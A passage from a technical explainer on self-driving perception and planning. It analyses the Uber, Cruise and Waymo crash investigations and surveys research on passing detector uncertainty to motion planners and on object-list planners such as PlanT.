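When perception changed an object's class, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already directly in the SUV's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still extrapolate the pedestrian's measured movement as long as the classification stayed "pedestrian".

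The NTSB's final report gives the following timeline. The 5.6-second entry comes from radar and the others from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | In the SUV's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the lane to the left | No |
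| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Fully |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Fully |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Based on the NTSB's measurements of the road, she covered about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres per second. A single position gives no speed or direction, but a straight line through two positions a second apart would have led into the SUV's lane.

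The lost history only partly explains the wrong predictions, because at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact the software had a short history again and still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the lane. She had moved at most half a metre since the software last reclassified her, which was presumably too little to outweigh the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle.

Uber's perception system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks never applied to her. The NTSB also attributes this failure to classify her to the lack of a crosswalk, since the design did not account for jaywalking.

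Passing along only one class may have made the errors worse. If perception gave vehicle, bicycle and "other" nearly equal scores, a small shift in those scores could change the label and erase the object's history. The NTSB doesn't give the scores, so this explanation is an inference. Researchers have measured the harm from discarding such uncertainty in other systems.

### Late braking and an inattentive operator

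Uber limited its software to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction within three seconds of detection would therefore have been early enough.

Uber's software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around the pedestrian. It then held back any braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the human operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

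After the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have achieved little, as the SUV would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Also raising the limit on jerk to the 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

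The operator was there to handle situations like this. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber had earlier gone from two operators per car to one. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

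In its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of operators, and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not list the lost tracking history. That is reasonable for an agency deciding what a test programme should have had in place, but the list explains little about the software. Either an attentive operator or good tracking could have prevented the harm.

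### Uber's repair

Uber kept the modular pipeline but changed how it predicted an object's path. The revised software used all of the object's earlier positions, even when its class had changed, and the goals that suited the new class. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

When the NTSB asked about the effect of these changes, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version detected the woman and classified her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software predicted that she would cross the SUV's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

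This is good evidence that a modular pipeline could have handled the situation, but weaker evidence that the change to tracking helped. The September software contained other changes, which the NTSB does not describe. Because the new version classified her correctly, it also may not have needed to carry her history across a change of class. Uber could have separated the effects by adding only the tracking change to the old software, but the NTSB reports no such test.

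Uber also said that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. It was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which the car needed early, uncertain predictions less than it would at 45 mph.

### San Francisco: a lost track

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, drove through a green light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she landed in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

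Published accounts appear to conflict on how well the Cruise car tracked the pedestrian. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the engineering firm Exponent determined that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both her and the Nissan. But Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the software lost track of her.

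The two statements refer to different moments. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines the investigators' findings into a timeline, part of which appears below. Time zero is the Cruise car's impact with the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Tracking of the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She comes into the car's view | Tracking begins |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Still tracked |
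| −2.0 | She is on the Nissan | Track dropped, intermittent detections follow |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane | Intermittent |
| −0.3 | The car is about to hit her | Last correct classification as a pedestrian |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands | Only "occupied space" ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Position wrong |
| 1.78 | The car stops | No track |
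| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | No track |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | No track |

Exponent's finding of accurate tracking covers the 35 seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, while Koopman's statement covers the time from two seconds before the Cruise car's impact. Exponent's timeline, as recorded in Luu's notes on the investigation, also has the track ending two seconds before that impact. The two accounts agree on the facts, but Axios' summary leaves out which period Exponent's finding covers.

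### A collision between two other road users

At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, while the track was still in the object list, the predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian. Koopman infers that the software could not represent such a collision or predict its results.

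The two predicted paths contained the relevant information, whereas the waving hand in the street scene was omitted. A planner could have compared the paths and slowed down in case something entered its lane. To do this, it would have needed to compare every pair of nearby objects and treat the usual predictions as unreliable after a collision.

In an internal exchange, Cruise employees described the idea that the car should anticipate such an event as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, because cars do hit pedestrians and throw them into other lanes. He argues that a collision a few feet away is reason enough for caution, even if the software could not predict where she would land.

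He also criticises the Cruise car for accelerating earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was walking through its lane. It sped up because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car would have stopped in time if it had sent a braking command as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the command about half a second later and slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either.

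The car braked in response to "occupied space", a region containing something that the software could not reliably classify or track but assumed might be a person. Like Autoware's raw obstacle points, this information could trigger braking, but it came too late to prevent the collision.

### Why the car moved again

After the car hit her, its collision detection subsystem chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). It based the choice on the type of road user involved, the point of impact and the estimated severity. It wrongly classified the impact as lateral, meaning a hit on the side of the car, and chose to pull over.

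The subsystem located impacts using tracking data from just before contact. By then the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The resulting track put her beside the car when she was in front of it.

The wrong position affected this decision, but the missing class did not, because the subsystem treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. A mapping error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

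The car began to pull over 0.05 seconds after it stopped, before any remote operator could assess the situation. Its left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. One wheel then spun against her body, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet.

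Koopman says the software in essence forgot a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away. Software that uses an object list could avoid this. With fields like those in Autoware's message, it could keep the record of a person who disappears close to the car, leave the existence probability high and let the position uncertainty grow until the sensors show that the space is empty. Koopman recommends that developers account for people who have dropped out of tracking but does not propose a specific method.

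Keeping such records has a drawback, because pedestrians disappear behind vans and into doorways all the time, and a car that stopped for each of them would block traffic. After a collision, however, waiting does little harm compared with moving, which can kill someone.

### Cruise's recall

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in November 2023 to update their collision detection subsystem. The company said the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had had the update. Cruise estimated that, before the update, the subsystem could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

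Cruise's recall mentions no change to tracking. Uber had changed how its software used an object's history, while Cruise changed what its software did after a collision. Cruise's change could prevent another dragging even if the track was wrong again, but it would not make the car brake any earlier for someone thrown into its lane.

As a simpler precaution, Koopman suggests that after any collision that may involve a person, the car should wait for remote staff before moving. This would work even when tracking has failed completely. San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads, and Koopman thinks the pressure to clear them quickly may explain why the Cruise car pulled over immediately. That reason does not appear in the public version of Exponent's analysis, which is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the analysis presents Cruise as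 favourably as possible.

### Phoenix: a pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was towing a backwards-facing pickup truck straight along a central turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A Waymo car in that lane came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

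The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) says that the software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo began installing a software update nine days after the collisions and finished in January 2024.

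One possible explanation is that the object list had no way to show that a vehicle was being towed. In a list like Autoware's, the tow truck and the pickup would have separate entries, and nothing would record that the truck was pulling the pickup. The pickup's heading would be close to that of an oncoming car, but its velocity would point the other way.

This could cause a collision. Suppose the pickup moves along the road at 10 metres per second while its body points 15 degrees to the left of its direction of travel. A predictor that assumes vehicles move in the direction they point would calculate that the pickup was moving left at 10 × sin 15° = 2.6 metres per second. The pickup's predicted position after two seconds would be 5.2 metres further left, leaving the lane clear, but the pickup would actually still be partly in the lane.

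This is an inference, because Waymo's recall report doesn't describe the format of the object records or how the predictor worked, and it lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". A "being towed" field may not have been necessary, since a predictor that extended the pickup's measured velocity would have kept the pickup's predicted path in the lane. A new field could also have gone unused, like the stop lines in Tartu.

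Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, yet it happened twice within minutes. Cars that share software also share its errors, so every car in the fleet that meets the same unusual vehicle can hit it. If a human driver misjudged the pickup, the next driver would be no more likely to do the same. Shared software also makes errors easier to fix, because Waymo could update every car once it had found the problem.

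### What crash reports can prove

The NTSB's timeline is strong evidence of which information one version of Uber's software discarded at one interface, and of how the predictions changed as a result. It can't show that a car with learned features or a single network would have stopped. Such a system might have recognised a person with a bicycle immediately, or it might have been trained on too few examples of people crossing at night away from crosswalks. Cars that drive without an object list, including Teslas, also crash.

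To compare architectures, researchers would have to run each one on the same sensor recordings and let its decisions change what happens next. Uber's re-simulation compared only two versions of the same pipeline. Researchers would also need to test ordinary drives, because a system that brakes at every uncertain detection would do very well on a recording of the Tempe crash. Crash reports leave out the drives on which an object list worked. Cruise's cars, for example, had driven more than five million miles before the 2023 crash, their first in which a pedestrian was injured.

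Investigators are also more likely to find a specific fault in a modular pipeline than in a single network, even if both fail equally often. The NTSB could reconstruct the software's predictions in the Tempe crash because the software had logged a class and a path for each moment. A single network that outputs only steering and braking leaves no such record unless its developers add extra outputs.

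## Passing the detector's uncertainty to the planner

Developers can keep the object list, with the readable records that the NTSB relied on in Tempe, and discard less information by attaching a measure of uncertainty to each record. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, survey three kinds of uncertainty in a detection: uncertainty about the object's state (such as its position and speed), its class, and whether it exists at all. They find that most prediction models ignore uncertainty about existence.

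### Mean and covariance

Many trackers already compute the uncertainty of an object's state. A Kalman filter, the classic method, stores a mean and a covariance for each object. The mean is the best estimate of the state, and the covariance is a table that gives the variance of each number in the state and how the errors in different numbers vary together.

For the cyclist in the street scene, the filter might extrapolate earlier movement to a position 18.4 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The detector then measures 18.0 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, so the new mean is 18.4 − 0.69 × (18.4 − 18.0) = 18.12 metres. The new standard deviation is 0.33 metres, smaller than either of the other two. If the detector misses the cyclist in the next frame, the filter has only its extrapolation,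 and the standard deviation grows again.

The usual interface passes on the 18.12 and drops the 0.33. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, attribute this to modular design, in which perception typically passes only the most likely state to prediction. Benchmarks reinforce this because they usually supply noise-free histories, for which a prediction model doesn't need covariances. Autoware's message includes covariances, but like the stop lines in Tartu, they have no effect unless the next module uses them.

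Dropping the uncertainty can matter a great deal. Suppose the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the best estimate of the sideways speed is zero. If the sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the chance that the cyclist is more than a metre further left after three seconds is about 1%. If the speed's standard deviation is 0.5 metres per second, the chance is 26%. A planner that receives only the best estimates would pass the cyclist in the same way in both cases.

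### Training a forecaster to use the covariance

Ivanovic and colleagues modified Trajectron++, an existing forecaster (a learned model for the prediction step), to take the covariance of each state as an additional input. For each object, a recurrent network processes the recent states and their covariances. The model adds up information about the object's neighbours, much as DeepSet-Q does, and assigns probabilities to 25 patterns of behaviour. For each pattern, it outputs a distribution over controls such as acceleration and steering rate, then converts this into a distribution over future positions.

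The extra input was not enough, they argue, because of how such models learn. Training maximises the log-probability of the recorded future. In one dimension, for a forecast with mean m and standard deviation σ and a recorded position y, this is

−ln σ − (y − m)² / (2σ²) + constant.

Over enough examples, the σ that gives the best score matches the actual errors. A smaller σ always improves the score when m equals y, but a small σ makes it much worse when m is wrong. The argument that training rewards forecasts that are too narrow is incomplete because it covers only the first case. The trained model was still badly overconfident on test data.

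Ivanovic and colleagues therefore added a penalty, the Bhattacharyya distance between the forecast and a bell curve centred on the recorded position with the tracker's own standard deviation s. For two curves with the same centre the distance is

½ ln((σ² + s²) / (2σs)),

which is zero when σ = s. With s = 0.5 metres, narrowing a perfectly centred forecast from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.05 improves the log-probability by 2.3 and adds a penalty of 0.8. The penalty weakens the incentive to be overconfident but does not remove it.

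The results fit this calculation. In a well-calibrated forecast, 86% of the true positions fall within two standard deviations of the mean. The table shows the actual share and the average error in the final position.

| Test | Share within two standard deviations: Trajectron++ | With covariance and penalty | Final error: Trajectron++ | With covariance and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 4.8 s ahead | 27% | 68% | 1.13 m | 1.16 m |
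| Vehicles, hand-labelled positions, 3 s ahead | 45% | 57% | 2.34 m | 2.12 m |
| Vehicles, real detector and tracker, 3 s ahead | 15% | 55% | 3.66 m | 3.09 m |

The last row is the most relevant to a real car because it uses lidar data and CenterPoint, Autoware's default detector. Trajectron++ was far too confident in this test. The modified version was 16% more accurate and better calibrated, though still overconfident.

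In a simulation of three charged particles, the group trained the model only on large covariances and then tested it on small ones. The forecasts narrowed to match, so the model uses the covariance it receives. But the results tables don't include a model that receives the covariance without the penalty, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

The covariances in the first two rows are also artificial, because they come from Kalman filters that Ivanovic and colleagues ran over labelled positions. With fixed noise settings, a filter's covariance depends mainly on how long it has tracked an object and hardly at all on how clear the detections were, so a half-hidden pedestrian gets about the same covariance as one in plain view.

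### Ambiguous matches and drifting errors

Trackers introduce another kind of uncertainty when they decide which new detection belongs to which track. Normally they choose one match and discard the alternatives. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) kept several plausible matches and weighted each by how well it fitted. This gave a modest improvement of 3.2–4.1% in three-second forecasts of nonlinear paths across four detectors.

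Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, instead express the ambiguity as part of the covariance, so that existing forecasters need only a new input layer and a new output layer. They use the law of total variance. If candidate detection k has weight wₖ, position μₖ and variance σₖ², and μ is the weighted mean position, then

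total variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)².

The first sum measures the uncertainty in each candidate's position, and the second measures the uncertainty about which candidate is correct. Suppose a tracker has two candidates for a pedestrian, 2 metres apart, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres each. The first sum is 0.09 and the second is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84. The total standard deviation is 0.96 metres, about three times that of either candidate. The mean is 0.6 metres from the more likely candidate, where neither detection puts the pedestrian, but the large variance shows that the mean is unreliable.

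The group computes each candidate's variance by dividing the squared width and height of the candidate's box by the detector's score, so halving the score doubles the variance. They describe this as a deliberately simple cue, not a calibrated estimate.

The forecaster also needs to be trained on realistic errors. Tracking errors drift, so a track that is half a metre too far left in one frame will probably be too far left in the next. Da Silva Martins and colleagues simulate this with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each new error is a fraction of the last one (85% at their setting, with a time step of one) plus fresh noise. They draw the amount of noise for each pedestrian from the measured errors of a real tracker. Switching from independent to drifting noise cut the average error of a forecaster called VISTA from 0.92 to 0.64 metres, but another called MART improved only from 0.60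 to 0.58.

In the full method, a teacher network learns from clean histories, and a student network receives the corrupted ones. The student learns to match the recorded future and the teacher's mean forecast, but not the teacher's covariance, which would be too small for a network with noisy input.

The next table gives results on real tracker output from Oxford Town Centre, a surveillance video of pedestrians. Each forecaster produces 20 forecasts per pedestrian, and the error shown is for the best one. Coverage is the share of true positions that fall inside regions meant to contain 95% of them.

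| Training | VISTA: error | Coverage | Region area | MART: error | Coverage | Region area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean histories | 1.57 m | 26% | 0.8 m² | 0.81 m | 83% | 10.8 m² |
| Clean histories, test input smoothed by a Kalman filter | 0.69 m | 46% | 0.6 m² | 0.76 m | 75% | 4.7 m² |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 m | 73% | 4.0 m² | 0.68 m | 95% | 8.8 m² |
| Simulated drifting errors | 0.64 m | 59% | 1.5 m² | 0.58 m | 97% | 11.7 m² |
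| Simulated errors and teacher | 0.56 m | 86% | 8.0 m² | 0.51 m | 98% | 8.8 m² |

VISTA's coverage improved, but its regions became almost ten times as large, and a planner would have to avoid them. MART improved on all three measures. Every row includes the covariance input, so the differences come from the training. In a separate test, Da Silva Martins and colleagues found that adding the covariance to the input helped all three forecasters they tried.

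This is good evidence that forecasters should be trained on the kinds of errors they will receive, but the data cover only pedestrians, most of them filmed by surveillance cameras. The method also does not handle missing observations or recover a track after the tracker confuses two people. It would not have restored the history that Uber's software dropped each time it changed an object's class.

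### Turning uncertainty into distance

A planner can use a covariance by keeping further away from uncertain objects. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a detector outputs a mean and a variance for each of the six numbers that define a box (three for its centre and three for its size). The planner then enlarges the obstacle on every side by a distance r, chosen so that the errors in both horizontal directions stay below r with a set probability.

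In the street scene, the delivery van's left side is 1.85 metres to the right of the car's centre line. The car is 1.9 metres wide, so if it drives straight on, it would clear the van by 0.9 metres. For a probability of 95%, r is about 2.24 standard deviations. If the van's position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the planner adds a margin of 0.45 metres and the car can go straight past. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the margin is 1.12 metres and the car has to move left or stop.

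This works only if the detector's variances reflect its real errors. On the KITTI driving dataset, higher predicted uncertainty went with larger errors on average. Chen and colleagues measured error as the share of the predicted and true boxes' combined area, seen from above, where the two don't overlap. It rose from 0.13 for the detections with the lowest predicted uncertainty to 0.49 for those with the highest. The link was much weaker for individual objects, with a correlation of 0.41. These results also don't show that a 95% margin contains the object 95% of the time.

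In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) found in closed-loop tests on nuPlan that a safety margin of the wrong size or shape can itself cause bad driving. Their planner surrounds each predicted position of another vehicle with an ellipse that should contain the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It then widens the ellipse by the dimensions of the two vehicles and keeps the car outside the widened region. This is the smallest region that guarantees the chosen probability, so any odd behaviour should come from the forecasts rather than from a crude safety margin.

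This planner was tested with two forecasters, Trajectron++ and HAICU, a nearly identical model that also takes class probabilities as input. In the same scene, the car kept smoothly to its lane with HAICU's better-calibrated forecasts but swerved hard to avoid badly shaped regions in Trajectron++'s forecasts.

On a dataset that includes class probabilities, HAICU's best forecast over three seconds was off by 0.63 metres on average, compared with 0.72 for Trajectron++. But nuPlan has no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its distinguishing input in the closed-loop tests. Shah and colleagues' driving results therefore support good calibration more than passing on class probabilities. They don't show whether class probabilities would have helped in a case like Tempe, where the assigned class kept changing.

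### The cost of caution

A planner that responds to every uncertain detection may be unable to make progress. Chen and colleagues tested a cautious planner in CARLA that treated unfamiliar objects, such as a rubbish bin or a street barrier, as obstacles to avoid. It took 42 seconds to complete one course with no unfamiliar objects and 55 seconds with two. At a crossroads with a doghouse and an unfamiliar moving vehicle, it failed every time near the turn because the uncertain obstacles left it no feasible path.

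Their own system, SIGMA, can query a large vision-language model in the cloud to identify such objects. To decide when to do so, SIGMA samples plausible positions for the obstacles, reruns the planner for each, and calculates how much resolving the uncertainty would lower the plan's cost on average. Near a cluster of obstacles, different samples led to very different paths. Elsewhere they often led to nearly the same path, so a query would have been wasted. Pham Cong and colleagues' test with hypothetical objects follows similar logic.

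SIGMA finished the course with two unfamiliar objects in 45 seconds. On a faster run, it needed two cloud queries, while a system that queried the cloud every five seconds needed four. The comparison shows that indiscriminate caution is inefficient, but Chen and colleagues did not test the same planner with and without enlarged obstacles. Much of SIGMA's advantage comes from a better model for identifying the objects.

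### Searching for errors that cause crashes

Average results can hide rare combinations of small errors that lead to a crash. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) presents a generative model built to find them. The model takes a map and the true objects in a scene, and outputs a list of detections that a particular detector might produce. Earlier models of this kind usually added errors to each object separately, but EMPERROR processes the whole scene together, so it can also generate duplicates, false objects and errors that affect a whole row of parked cars.

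A set of hidden numbers controls which errors appear. The tool starts from their most typical values and changes them step by step to bring the planned path closer to another object. It limits how far each number can move to keep the errors plausible. Each search stops when the plan leads to a collision or after 100 steps, and the tool runs up to five searches per scene.

The tested planner was a Transformer trained by imitation. It took the detected boxes, a map, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and output a three-second trajectory. The group trained a separate copy for each of three camera-based detectors, using the nuScenes dataset.

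| Detector imitated | Collision rate with typical errors | After the search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 5.88% | 65% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 6.20% | 85% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 6.28% | 75% |

The harmful errors were similar in size to DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. They mostly affected the planned speed, for example by making the planner accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic.

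The search looks for the worst plausible case in each scene, so the final rates do not estimate how often a car would crash. The test was also open-loop, so the planner could not correct itself in the next frame, and no validation layer checked its trajectories. The planner was weak to begin with, colliding in more than 3% of scenes with typical errors. Hanselmann and colleagues do show that the size of a detection error is a poor guide to the harm it can do. They did not test whether a planner that also received covariances would perform better.

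### Scoring detectors by their effect on the plan

Average precision, the usual score for detectors, penalizes a missed car equally whether it is parked out of the way or directly ahead. An early alternative, Planning KL Divergence, measures how much a neural planner's plan changes when it is given the detector's output instead of the true objects. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that this score depends on one particular planner. A worse score may come from the detector, or from a planner that responds badly to a harmless error.

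A cost function fitted to human driving replaces the planner. The cost rises when the car leaves its lane, steers or accelerates hard, or comes close to other road users. The weight on each object's error is how quickly the cost changes when the object's position changes.

In one of their examples, a car approaches another head-on, and two forecasts of the other car's path are equally inaccurate. The forecast that veers into the first car's way has a sensitivity of 0.90, the one that veers away has 0.21, and the true path has 0.57. A forecast's weight is 1 plus any amount by which its sensitivity exceeds the true path's. The dangerous forecast therefore gets a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one gets 1, so the same error counts a third more in the dangerous forecast.

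Ivanovic and Pavone change the matching rule for detectors. nuScenes counts a detection as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true object. They divide this distance by 1 plus the object's sensitivity, so a limit of 2 metres becomes 1 metre for an object with a sensitivity of 1. Under the stricter rule, the score of a detector from the company Megvii fell, which means that some of its errors involved objects that mattered to the plan. The most serious errors were detections of nonexistent objects right beside the car.

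The rule can only lower a score, and the experiment applied it to only one detector, so the results don't show that the new metric would change which detector a developer picks. A developer who has already chosen a planner may also prefer a metric tied to it, since the errors that matter are the ones that worsen that planner's decisions.

### Objects without a record

A covariance cannot help the planner avoid an object that has no record, such as the child beside the van. Without a record, the planner has neither an estimated position to avoid nor a variance to tell it how much extra room to leave. The existence probability in Autoware's message has the same limitation, because it describes only objects already on the list.

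Perception could send the planner every weak detection with its score and leave the decision to the planner. The planner would then need a well-calibrated probability for each detection. Wang and colleagues describe representing and passing on this uncertainty as an open problem. One direction they consider promising is to give the prediction module perception's internal feature maps, so that prediction no longer depends on a yes-or-no decision about whether each object is there.

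## Planners given perfect object lists in simulation

A privileged planner receives the simulator's exact object list, with no missing, false or misplaced records. If the car still drives badly, the fault lies in the planner or in something the list has no field for.

Many of the tests use the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or traffic violation. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.6 scores 54.

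### PlanT: one token per object

In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer to drive from an object list. Each vehicle within 30 metres becomes one token, the unit of input to a Transformer. Each token starts as six numbers, which for a vehicle are its speed, position (two numbers), orientation, width and length. Two more tokens describe the route ahead as boxes one lane wide and up to 10 metres long. The network first converts each set of six numbers into a longer vector and adds a learned vector that marks it as a vehicle or a route segment. As in DeepSet-Q, the order of the tokens makes no difference.

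DeepSet-Q adds up its records with equal weight, whereas a Transformer calculates a weight for each one. An extra token collects the information for the plan. The network compares this token with every other token to get a relevance value for each, then converts the values into weights that add up to 1. For three cars with values of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The extra token then receives a weighted average of the cars' vectors. The vehicle tokens exchange information in the same way, and the process repeats over several layers. A small recurrent network turns the result into four future positions for the self-driving car.

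PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver called the expert over about 95 hours of simulated driving. Unlike PlanT, the expert also knew what the other vehicles were about to do.

The test used Longest6, a set of 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres each in dense traffic. The table compares PlanT with systems that use a denser format.

| Source of the information | Object list | Image or learned features |
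|---|---|---|
| Simulator (exact) | 81.4 (PlanT) | 77.5 (PlanCNN) |
| Camera and lidar | 57.7 (PlanT with a perception module) | 47.3 (TransFuser) |

PlanCNN receives the same vehicles and route as PlanT, but as an image drawn from above. TransFuser, a leading sensor-based system at the time, plans from learned features. Another such system, LAV, scored 32.7. The expert scored 76.9, lower than PlanT, partly because it sometimes stopped in the middle of a junction, while PlanT learned to wait outside. PlanT's score varied by about 6.5 points between evaluations, so its leads over the expert and PlanCNN may be due to chance.

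An exact list is not enough for good driving. A hand-written planner with the same list scored below 40. It assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant speed, and it was so cautious that it often got stuck. The list's contents also matter. PlanT's score fell to 72.3 when the list omitted the vehicles' speeds and to 72.9 when it omitted the vehicles behind the car.

### Finding the car that mattered

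Because each token stands for one object, PlanT's attention weights give every vehicle a relevance score. To check these scores, Renz and colleagues let the expert drive with only PlanT's highest-ranked vehicle visible to it. The expert kept 97% of its normal driving score, compared with 29% when only the nearest vehicle was visible.

PlanCNN has no attention weights, so vehicles were ranked by how much its plan changed when each one was removed. When the expert saw only the top-ranked vehicle, it kept 83% of its usual driving score.

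The test shows that PlanT's weights usually pick out the vehicle a good driver would need to react to. It doesn't show that PlanT's own plan depends on that vehicle. Testing that would require removing the vehicle from PlanT's input. The weights also sometimes fail, for instance by ranking a car close behind higher than the one that matters.

### Five more kinds of object

PlanT would receive at most one of the four records in the street scene, the cyclist's. The other three objects are more than 30 metres away, and PlanT has no token for pedestrians at any distance. The first version of CARLA's public benchmark did not penalise slow driving, and pedestrians hardly mattered at low speeds. Cars could also ignore stop signs. The second version enforces higher speeds and adds harder situations such as roadworks.

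*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) therefore added pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights to the list. A stop sign or red light appears as a box at the line the car must not cross. PlanT had received only a red-or-green signal, with no information about where to stop. PlanT 2.0 also receives the speed limit and a small image of the road layout. Its range extends to 100 metres ahead so that it can judge whether to overtake into the oncoming lane.

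Some of the new entries depend on knowledge of the simulator. The list includes pedestrians only while they are moving, because CARLA's pedestrians stand still until the car approaches, and a car that waited for them to cross first would never get past. The list would therefore omit the pedestrian waving at the crosswalk. Static objects appear only if they belong to roadworks, since no other static objects currently matter in CARLA.

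On an updated version of Longest6, PlanT 2.0 scored 74.7, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert it had learned from. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 and PDM-Lite 61.6 on a version of the driving score adjusted for long routes. Without the test town in its training data, PlanT 2.0's score fell to 13.4.

### Editing the list one object at a time

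An engineer can move a traffic cone in an object list by changing two numbers, which is much easier than making the same change in camera images and lidar data. Gerstenecker and colleagues took advantage of this to find out why PlanT 2.0 failed.

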